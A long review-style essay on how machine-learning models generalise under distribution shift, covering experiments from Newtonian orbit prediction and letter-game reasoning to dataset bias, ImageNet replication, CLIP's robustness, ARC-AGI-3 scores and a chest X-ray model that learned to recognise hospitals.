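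The planets moved according to Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the model had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, then looked for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different nonsensical formulas. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. A simple method that copied the most similar known cases recovered Newton's law all five times when given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was possible with the right information.

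Missing context may explain part of the difficulty. A planet much lighter than its sun follows the same orbit whatever its mass, so its positions don't reveal the mass that the force depends on. But Vafa and colleagues gave the model two true forces from every system they tested it on, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They trained another model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and its answers followed a different wrong formula.

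The same paper suggests what models learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on 20 million games of Othello. The transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time. When the researchers trained a network further to reconstruct the board from the moves, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. Predicting the next move doesn't require distinguishing boards that allow the same moves, so the networks tended to treat such boards alike. The training task, as well as the dataset, determined which facts the model kept.

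The transformer trained on Othello games was right 95.6% of the time on a new task, working out which player had more pieces, compared with 75.4% for the same design without that training. An incomplete picture of the game can therefore still transfer fairly well, as long as the new task doesn't depend too much on the missing parts.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit model's failure to two features of its design. The first was how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 strips and given each strip its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring strips were as unrelated as those for opposite ends of the solar system, so the model had to learn the layout of space from the data. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds in its internal map. In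 a simpler one-dimensional problem, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of strips required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

They then gave models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up. This improved the predictions, but the models still didn't work in Newton's way. The second feature turned out to be how much of the past a model could use:

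| Past positions available | How well its internal activity encodes the force (R²) | How well it encodes the shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 past positions, the models apparently fitted an ellipse to them and extended it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done before Newton. With only two, they had to compute the force. The models that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the less Newtonian model.

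This shows that transformers can learn to represent the force, but Liu and colleagues gave the models a lot of help. The researchers knew that Newton's law needs only the current and previous positions, so they limited the model to those. Every orbit in their data also had a sun of the same mass, so the force depended on position alone. They expect a model that represents forces to cope better with situations outside its training data, but call this speculation.

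Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller version of the force task to three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all presumably trained on a lot of physics text. For each of five solar systems, the prompt contained 450 positions and ten true values of the force, but didn't label these values as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newer models have replaced all three, and five systems are too few for a firm conclusion, but learning Newton's law from text evidently didn't guarantee that a model would use it where it applied.

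### The same output from different networks

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still differ internally. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, used small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers then used gradient descent, the usual method, to train another network to draw exactly the same skull.

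Each unit's activity in these networks can also be displayed as a picture. In the bred network, the units divided the skull into sensible parts and reused them, for instance to keep it symmetrical. The trained network built the skull from disconnected pieces that interfered with one another. When the researchers varied individual weights, the bred network tended to produce other plausible skulls, but the trained network rarely did. Kumar and colleagues compare the trained network to messy software with the same logic copied into many places.

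The two networks produce the same outputs, so no test of those outputs could tell them apart. The difference matters only when something changes, such as when somebody wants to adapt the network to a new picture. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models may have the same disorder, and that it would hurt them most where training examples are sparse. But a network that draws one skull doesn't need to learn about skulls in general, while a language model has to handle millions of related sentences, which may lead it to reuse what it learns. The bred network's history also differed in several ways, including a structure that grew over time, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made it tidier.

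### Step-by-step reasoning on new combinations

Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether this ability extends to combinations missing from the training data. They trained models to apply two operations to short strings of letters. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. A shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem names two operations to perform in turn, and the model has to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

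There are four ordered pairs of operations. The models got every problem right on pairs that had appeared in training. When the researchers trained the models on three pairs and tested them on the fourth, which was shifting twice, the models got only 0.01% of the problems completely right. The intermediate string was always correct, but the final answer was almost always wrong.

A model trained only on rotation followed by a shift had to rotate the letters HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first rotation, then shifted that string and answered HFCU. A second rotation would have returned the original HUSP. The model had apparently learned the two operations as a fixed routine and followed it despite the instruction. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on every string of three or five letters.

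When Zhao and colleagues continued the training with a mixture in which about 0.015% of the examples used the new combination, the models quickly learned it. The models were therefore capable of the task and had failed because of a gap in the training data. Zhao and colleagues warn against relying on such repairs, because each one fills only a gap that somebody has noticed.

However, some of their tests were impossible. In the hardest condition, the models had never seen one of the operations, and its name was an arbitrary symbol that the prompt didn't explain. A score of zero there reflects missing context and isn't evidence of poor reasoning. Shifting twice is a much fairer test, because the models had seen the shift as both a first and a second step.

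Zhao and colleagues partly answer the common objection that the models were small and had learned nothing except this letter game. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and the larger ones failed in the same way. They also took two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3-14B (14 billion), and trained them further on the game. Both were perfect on familiar combinations, but on a new combination LLaMA3-8B got only 8.5% completely right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%.

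These results show that broad earlier training doesn't protect a model after heavy training on a narrow task. They don't show how well a large general model would do without the narrow training if the operations were explained in plain English. Developers rarely disclose what commercial models were trained on, so outsiders can't be sure which combinations are new to them. Repeating the experiment properly on a frontier model would require its developer to train another copy on altered data, which would be very expensive.

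The word "mirage" in the title also seems too strong for a game with two operations. A learner that has seen only three combinations has little reason to treat the operations as separate parts that can be recombined. Showing it hundreds of operations in thousands of combinations might have given it a reason, and researchers can test directly whether variety has this effect.

### How varied the training tasks must be

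Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the range of tasks in training in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* In-context learning means working out a new task from examples in the prompt, without further training. Each task was a hidden rule that multiplied each of ten numbers by its own weight and added the results. The model saw up to 50 examples of a rule and had to predict the next answer.

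Each task's ten weights define a direction in ten-dimensional space, so the angle between two directions measures how different two tasks are. The researchers trained 12 small transformers, each on tasks within a certain angle of one central direction. This limit rose in steps from 15 degrees for the first model to 180 degrees for the last, which covers every direction. They then tested each model on tasks at all angles, including some almost opposite to the central direction.

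Models trained on a range narrower than about 120 degrees did well within it and worse outside it. Models trained on a wider range did about equally well on all tasks, even those excluded from training that were nearly opposite the centre of the range. When the researchers added noise to the answers, the shift between these two patterns happened at about 135 degrees.

The models with wide training did better on tasks outside their training range than an ideal statistician with the same experience would have, because they hadn't fitted that range as closely. A statistician who assumed that the range included every possible task would interpret any new task as the closest one within it, and would get it wrong. The models with narrow training needed fewer examples than a standard regression to do well on familiar tasks. A model can therefore gain accuracy by relying on the limits of its training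 data, but it loses accuracy when the tasks change.

The 120-degree threshold makes the result look better than it is. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given one, so tasks within 120 degrees of the centre make up about 94% of all possible tasks, and tasks within 135 degrees over 99%. The models extrapolated impressively given how different the excluded tasks were, but they had to be trained on almost all possible tasks to do so. Some ability appeared with narrower training. A model trained within 45 degrees, which covers less than 1% of tasks, already did better outside its range than the ideal statistician.

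Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models while varying both the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and their range. Models trained on few tasks memorised them and failed on all others. Models trained on many similar tasks could handle new ones from the same range, but they needed many tasks from a wide range to handle new ones from anywhere. Similarly, adding more adult stays to the sepsis records would not add any children.

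These models also had an advantage over Zhao and colleagues' models in the letter game. The examples in their prompts almost fully determined the rule, so they only had to learn a general way of using examples. The letter-game models had to learn the meaning of each operation during training. Variety in training seems to help most when the prompt supplies the facts specific to the new task.

### A new rule stated in the prompt

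A model can still ignore information in its prompt, and its training affects whether it does. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared two common methods of further training on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model that can read text and images. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers and receives a reward when they are right.

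One task was a card game in which the model had to reach 24 using the number on each of four cards exactly once. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The training version used compass directions such as "northeast", while the test version used turns such as "slightly left".

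| Test under the changed rule | Starting point | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The figures are the share of card games solved and the share of navigation steps that were correct. Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse in all four tests. In the text version of navigation, choosing turns at random would have scored far above 1.3%, so the model was probably still giving compass directions. The prompt contained the new rule, so the model was not missing context. It had learned to answer without using that part of the prompt, which never changed during training. Fine-tuning on a single rule can therefore remove an ability the model already had.

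Reinforcement learning improved the results in every test, but Chu and colleagues' title makes the contrast sound simpler than it is. After reinforcement learning, the model still failed about 85% of the card games under the changed rule. It also needed some supervised fine-tuning first, to make it answer in a consistent format. During reinforcement learning, a checking program told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. Allowing more attempts led to better generalisation. The two methods therefore differed in the experience they gave the model as well as in what they rewarded. Imitating answers under many different rules might also have taught the model to read the rule, since a model that ignored it would then have made mistakes in training.

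### Gaps cut into real tables

The letter games and simulated planets leave out much of what makes real records difficult. In *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) instead used 15 real tables, on subjects such as strokes, bank loans and the strength of concrete. They removed certain categories or ranges of values from the training data, then tested models on a random fifth of each complete table. This creates a known coverage gap in data that people collected for ordinary purposes.

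The models were simple regressions, which give each feature a weight. To compensate for the missing rows, the researchers took starting guesses for the weights from a language model. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The impact of age on stroke is" and measured how likely it was to continue with "positive" or "negative". If "positive" was three times as likely as "negative", the starting guess was the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. They averaged the guesses over many phrasings and let the regression depart more freely from the average when the phrasings disagreed more.

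The borrowed guesses improved the results on 13 of the 15 tables and, on average, recovered 42% of the performance lost by removing the rows. This supports the argument that varied text contains some of what a single dataset leaves out. The language model may have read about the 14 public tables, so the researchers also included a private table of 508 cancer patients. The method can supply general knowledge, such as the effect of age on strokes, but not a local fact like Dale's debts.

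Rezaeimanesh and colleagues also looked for tables on which limited or shifted data would make models noticeably worse, since otherwise there would be no loss to recover. This is a reasonable way to test a remedy, but it means the losses in their experiment aren't typical of real datasets. To find out how much accuracy models usually lose, researchers have to test them on new data that hasn't been selected or altered to make them fail.

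## Tests on data collected elsewhere, later or for new tasks

If two collections of photographs were both fair samples of what people see, nobody could tell which collection a photograph came from. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They trained a simple classifier to identify which collection a picture came from, using 1,000 pictures from each of 12 collections that researchers commonly used. It was right on 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures.

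This is partly because the collections had different purposes, with some holding street scenes and others single objects. But when the classifier had only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, it still identified the right collection 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly had side views, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

Torralba and Efros then tested whether the differences affected car recognition. They scored models by average precision, which reaches 100 when a model ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one. Models averaged 53.4 on the collection they were trained on and 27.5 on the others. The score fell from 96.9 to 26.7 for a model trained on Caltech-101, but only from 35.2 to 32.6 for one trained on PASCAL.

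These drops can be misleading because some collections are easier than others. Comparing models on the same test is safer. By that measure, the effect of training on a different collection already varied widely in 2011. On PASCAL's car pictures, a model trained on ImageNet scored 36.0, slightly better than the model trained on PASCAL. On a collection called SUN09, the model trained on SUN09 scored 28.2, while the best model trained elsewhere scored 14.7, about half as much.

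### Bigger collections are still easy to tell apart

Researchers spent the next decade building much larger and more varied collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on three of them: YFCC, which comes from the photo site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. A modern network correctly identified which collection a picture came from 84.7% of the time, where guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a check, Liu and He also split one collection at random into three, and the network did no better than chance on new pictures.

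They also trained a network without labels on each of six image collections and tested each network on all six. Every network did best on its own collection, but the gap varied with the source of the pictures. On LAION, which comes from the same web crawl as DataComp, the DataComp network had a loss of 1.801, close to the 1.779 of LAION's own network. On YFCC, the DataComp network's loss was 2.216, against 1.761 for YFCC's own network. A network trained on a mixture of all six, with no more pictures in total, had the best average loss.

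However, a network can identify a picture's source by something unrelated to what the picture shows. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) noticed that the original pictures differ in size between collections. Resizing them all to the same size before training leaves faint traces. To test whether networks used these traces, the researchers generated meaningless textures. Of 1,000 made at 100 by 100 pixels, a size typical of DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. When the researchers shrank every real picture to 112 pixels and enlarged it again, which blurs the traces, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

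They then grouped the pictures by content, using a network trained to ignore changes of scale, and checked how well the groups matched the collections. The match was 47%, against 33% expected by chance. They conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content.

That conclusion seems to go a little too far. Grouping finds only the largest differences among pictures, such as animals against buildings, and two collections can differ in smaller ways that still matter. When Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a simple classifier on the same content features, it identified the source 67% of the time. Liu and He's network was right 68% of the time on pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, where presumably few traces of the original size remain. The collections probably differ in content, but by less than the 84.7% accuracy suggests. The traces of original size are also a good example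 of a shortcut that nobody created on purpose.

### ImageNet built a second time

A gentler test is to rebuild a dataset using its original procedure and see whether existing models do as well on the new version. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check them using the original instructions. This gave them 10,000 new test pictures.

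Every model did worse on the new test data. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. With a test set of 10,000 pictures, chance could explain a difference of about one point.

The newest models' scores fell slightly less than the older models' did, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against the reason many people had for expecting a drop, which was that models might have become fitted to the original test pictures after researchers had spent almost ten years choosing models by their scores on them. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most old scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. By keeping only the easiest candidate pictures, they could bring the scores back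 almost exactly to their original levels.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why the new pictures were harder. The rebuilders had tried to match the share of workers who agreed that a picture fitted its label, but a small number of workers gives only a noisy estimate of it. For example, there might be 900 poor candidates that 60% of all workers would accept and 100 good ones that 90% would accept. If ten workers looked at each picture and the rebuilders kept those with at least nine votes, they would keep about 74 good pictures and 42 poor ones that scored well by chance. All of these pictures scored at least 90%, but new workers would accept them only 79% of the time.

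Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes and corrected for this effect, which left 3.6 points (± 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. So when people collect new data from the same source by the same procedure, most of the apparent failure can come from how they cleaned the data, and the remaining loss is fairly small. This is only limited reassurance, because people outside laboratories rarely work with data gathered that carefully.

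### Real shifts, chosen because they hurt

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. Each dataset divides its cases into groups, such as hospitals, cameras, countries or years. One has photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, and a model has to identify the animals in photographs from cameras it was not trained on. In another, a model has to classify land use in satellite images from later years than its training images. A model trained in the standard way was right on 55.3% of the images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. The training data included both regions, but in different proportions.

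Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if the shift made models substantially worse. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to help people find remedies, but it means the ten datasets can't show how often shifts harm performance. People who cite WILDS as evidence that models fail in real use rarely mention its appendix, which lists shifts left out because performance didn't drop. These include changes of place when models recognise objects from a car, and changes of reviewer or year when they judge whether restaurant reviews are favourable.

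By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of training methods for handling distribution shift, including invariant risk minimisation. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested nine methods on the same benchmark, DomainBed. It uses seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They held out one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one held out. Across all settings and repeats, they trained 45,900 networks.

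One of the nine methods was ordinary training on all the visible domains together. When carried out carefully, it matched or outperformed the specialised methods. It also beat the best published results on four of the datasets by one or two points, partly because it used a larger network than most earlier work.

Earlier claims of progress were weak because many papers did not say how they had chosen their methods' settings. Choosing settings by their score on the hidden domain amounts to looking at the answers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since any such rule is itself an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones. Their result is from 2020, and some later methods have done better. In 2021, for example, Junbum Cha and colleagues gained a few points by averaging a network's weights over the course of training,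 a method that doesn't look for stable relations.

### Accuracy on the line

When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the new ImageNet pictures against its accuracy on the old ones, the points lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A model that scored 70% on the old test gets about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% gets about 68.6%. *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) tested how widely this pattern holds, using more than 100,000 models and 60 shifts in images and text. The models varied in design, settings and amount of training data. Most of the shifts made all of them worse by similar amounts, and the old score often predicted the new one precisely. Researchers call this relationship "accuracy on the line".

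The moderate version of the argument about missing context would be much weaker if held-out scores predicted scores elsewhere. They predict which model will be better but not how good it will be, because nobody can use the old data to work out the slope and height of the line relating the two sets of scores. That requires labeling new cases and testing at least a few models on them. Miller concludes that the sensitivity to new data is probably a property of the benchmark datasets themselves, and that better algorithms alone won't easily remove it.

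The line also doesn't always appear. Scores on tissue slides from a new hospital, for instance, followed a line much less closely. For the coloured digits from the last section, the line would slope downward, because the more a model used colour, the better it would score on the old data and the worse on the new.

In 2025 Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues used this contrast to criticise the benchmarks researchers use to find out whether avoiding shortcuts makes a model more robust. A benchmark can show this only if the shortcut stops working in the new data. If the colour had still matched the label 78% of the time in the test, a model that followed colour would again have beaten one that read the digits perfectly, which would have scored 75%. Salaudeen and colleagues work out conditions under which a test does penalise shortcuts, and show that under those conditions accuracy on the old data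 and accuracy on the new data should not have a strong positive correlation. Most popular benchmarks do show such a correlation, so they consider those benchmarks unsuitable for this purpose. This would also help explain why ordinary training did so well in DomainBed.

The shifts in WILDS are real, so if shortcuts usually keep working between real hospitals or cameras, that is arguably a fact about the world and not a fault in the test. This makes the test reasonable for a company that wants good average results in new places. It is less reassuring where a rare reversal of the correlation behind a shortcut would do serious harm, because results on shifts without a reversal give little evidence of how a model will perform when one occurs.

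### Tables lose more than pictures do

Most of these tests use photographs. A picture of a dog contains nearly everything needed to label it a dog, in any country and any year, so P(Y|X) can change little. A row in a table has perhaps a dozen columns, and two people with identical rows can differ in unrecorded ways that affect the outcome, so P(Y|X) can change more.

In 2023 Jiashuo Liu, Tianyu Wang, Peng Cui and Hongseok Namkoong tested 86,000 combinations of models and settings on natural shifts in five tabular datasets. In one task, models trained on census records from one state predicted whether people in another state earned above a certain amount. The researchers used a method that Namkoong had developed with other colleagues to divide each loss of accuracy into a part caused by different inputs and a part caused by a different relation between inputs and outcome.

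The method compares the model's errors on the same kinds of people in both places. Suppose a model trained in one state is wrong about 10% of employees and 20% of self-employed people there. Employees make up 80% of workers, so its overall error is 12%. In a second state, half the workers are self-employed, and the model is wrong about 10% of employees and 30% of the self-employed, or 20% overall. With the second state's mix of workers but the first state's error rates, the error would have been 15%. So three of the eight extra points come from the different mix, and five come from self-employed people in the second state having different incomes from those with the same records in the first. The full method makes this comparison only for kinds of people found in both places, and attributes the rest of the change in error to a difference in inputs.

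Changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind of shift in their tables, whereas most image benchmarks had led people to study changes in P(X). Some conclusions from those benchmarks didn't carry over. In particular, a model's score on the old data was a less reliable guide to its score on the new data when P(Y|X) changed a lot.

This kind of change suggests that something outside the table differs between the two places, as the depot did for the parcels. One example was a model trained on Californians and tested in Puerto Rico. How well a person speaks English affects earnings differently in the two places, but the standard version of the task has no column for it. Adding that column can help in a way that adding more people from California can't.

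But the inference isn't certain. The same loss would appear if two places defined the outcome differently, or if the same cause really had a different effect in each, as when a poor harvest affects prices differently near a port. An analyst has to know the places to tell which explanation is right. The method can identify the kind of people for whom the relation changed most, so the analyst at least knows where to ask. Five datasets are also too few to generalize to all tabular data, though the finding is what one would expect from records with so few columns.

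### CLIP and the dispute over scale

In 2021 the model CLIP seemed to be an exception to the pattern for pictures. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained it to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. To classify a new picture, a user gives CLIP a list of captions, such as "a photo of a dog", and takes the best match. CLIP therefore needs no examples from ImageNet. Radford and colleagues compared it with ResNet-101, a network that was trained on ImageNet in the usual way and had the same score on the original test.

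| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

CLIP did much better on the shifted tests than earlier models with similar ImageNet scores. When Radford and colleagues used ImageNet to train a classifier on CLIP's features, its ImageNet score rose by about nine points but its average score on the shifted tests fell slightly, so the extra accuracy was apparently specific to ImageNet.

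CLIP differed from earlier models in so many ways that the comparison alone couldn't show what had made it robust. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the amount of training data, its variety, the use of captions in training, their use in testing, and the training objective. In one experiment, they recovered the original Flickr text for more than 400,000 ImageNet pictures and trained a model on the pictures and text together, as CLIP had been trained. This model was no more robust than an ordinary ImageNet model. They concluded that the variety of the training pictures explained most of CLIP's robustness, and that the other four factors explained little or none.

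CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the internet, which include plenty of sketches and toys. It may therefore do well on sketches because they aren't a shift from its training data, rather than because it is robust to shift.

Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in two ways, with different results. In 2023 they measured how similar each test picture was to its closest match in the ImageNet training set, then removed from a large web collection every picture that was more similar to that test picture. A CLIP model trained on the remaining pictures therefore had no closer matches to the test than an ImageNet model has. It did worse on some tests, but overall it stayed well ahead of ordinary ImageNet models, so near copies of the test pictures weren't the main explanation for its lead.

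In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted a web collection to obtain one training set with only natural photographs and another with only renditions, such as drawings and paintings. Models trained on the photographs alone did much worse on renditions than models whose training data included some renditions. The researchers write that training on web-scale data merely gives the illusion of generalising beyond the training distribution.

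The two results are fairly consistent. A model needs to have seen sketches, but not one much like the sketch in the test. This is real generalisation, though to images less different from the training data than the table suggests. Similarly, Goddard and colleagues found that models handled new simulated tasks well only after training on nearly the whole range.

Calling it an illusion seems harsh if the aim is a model that works. Someone who wants to classify sketches doesn't need to care whether the ability came from abstract understanding or from a million sketches. The distinction matters for styles that don't exist yet or are rare online, such as pictures from a new kind of medical scanner. Defenders of scale can argue that such cases become rarer as collections grow, and they are probably right about pictures. But all of this evidence concerns coverage gaps. A sketch of a dog still contains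 the information a model needs to label it, so none of these experiments tests whether scale makes up for a fact missing from the input.

### Games that no model has played before

As training collections grew to include much of the internet, it became hard to find existing data that a model hadn't been trained on. One solution is to create new tasks. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small turn-based games played on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions and must experiment to learn what the moves do and what counts as winning. People with no preparation solved all of the games.

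The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a scoring method that is stricter than a percentage usually implies. The reference for each level is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A model's score is the square of the ratio of the reference to its own number of actions, capped at 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the reference gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the reference would score about 63%.

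At release, ARC Prize scored the best model at 0.37%. After rescoring in April, the best score was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the commentator Alberto follows the next few models and says that if the trend continued, AI systems would master the benchmark by the end of the year. By one measure, they had mastered it by September.

| Model | ARC Prize's standard set-up | With the model's earlier reasoning kept |
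|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The second column of scores exists because a language model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is software that describes the state of the game to the model and carries out the moves it chooses. In July, OpenAI complained that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when it kept the reasoning and let the model condense long histories. Going from 7.8% to 38.3% would be nearly a fivefold gain, so the two figures may not come from the same games.

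Harnesses can also give a model human knowledge about a task. With a harness that researchers had built by hand for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said that a harness made for the benchmark isn't acceptable, but that general settings any customer can use are fair, as long as the tester states them along with the cost.

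ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores in two harnesses. In the standard harness, where Astra can carry forward only the notes it saves, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the other, which preserves its reasoning between moves, it scored above 98% at every level from medium upwards. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, since the conditions are the same for all of them, while the higher score better shows what Astra can do when its user preserves its reasoning. By either score, a claim made in March 2026 that frontier models can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game was out of date within six months.

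It is harder to judge how unfamiliar the games still were. The games in the scored set were not public, but their format was, and companies developing models after March could train them on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's jump with its much smaller gain over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less usual way. Ning thinks this fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. If he is right, Opus 5 resembles CLIP, which could handle new sketches because it had learned from sketches. Astra does much better than Opus 5, but no comparable result for it on a private set has appeared, so it isn't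 clear whether the same applies to it.

Unlike photographs, the games test whether a model can act to find information missing from its input, because it isn't given the rules at the start. Lysford's 2022 model could not do this because it had only the records its makers supplied. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned the unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This result is evidence against the view that a system trained on data can never obtain context that its training left out.

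It does not yet refute the strong version of the argument, which would take a system that notices without a hint that something is missing. The lack of instructions in a game is a strong hint. The designers have also guaranteed that every fact a player needs is somewhere on the grid, that a few kinds of action are enough to find it, and that a solution exists. Jaeger would call this a small world, with some justification. In the example of the river with the polluting factory, the readings looked complete, nothing prompted the analyst to explore, and experiments on the fish could not have revealed the official's debts.

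EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of tasks from paid professions. Even in GDPval, somebody has already written out each task and collected the files it needs. In ordinary work, such as in a hospital or an office, part of the job is to find out which files are needed.

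## Deployed systems, and studies of what their data left out

Hospitals and companies have used predictive models on live cases for years, and some of these models did much worse than their developers had reported. Researchers who investigated why could seldom rerun events with one thing changed, so most of their explanations are less certain than those from experiments. In one well-known case, however, the researchers could rebuild the training data and try again.

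### A network that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used another 3,807 from Indiana only for testing. The screening was simulated, so the results didn't affect any patient's treatment. The table gives each network's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

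| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals ranked Indiana's patients about as well as it ranked patients within each of those hospitals. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. People usually cite the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which makes it look as if the network got much worse in Indiana. The figure that needs explaining is the 0.931, which is the network's score on the two hospitals' patients combined.

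Pneumonia was labeled on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH's, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without. A classifier that knew only which hospital each X-ray came from would achieve an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but it could also identify the hospital from most regions of the image alone. Another network distinguished X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those from its wards every time. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers discovered only when they looked through the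 images by hand.

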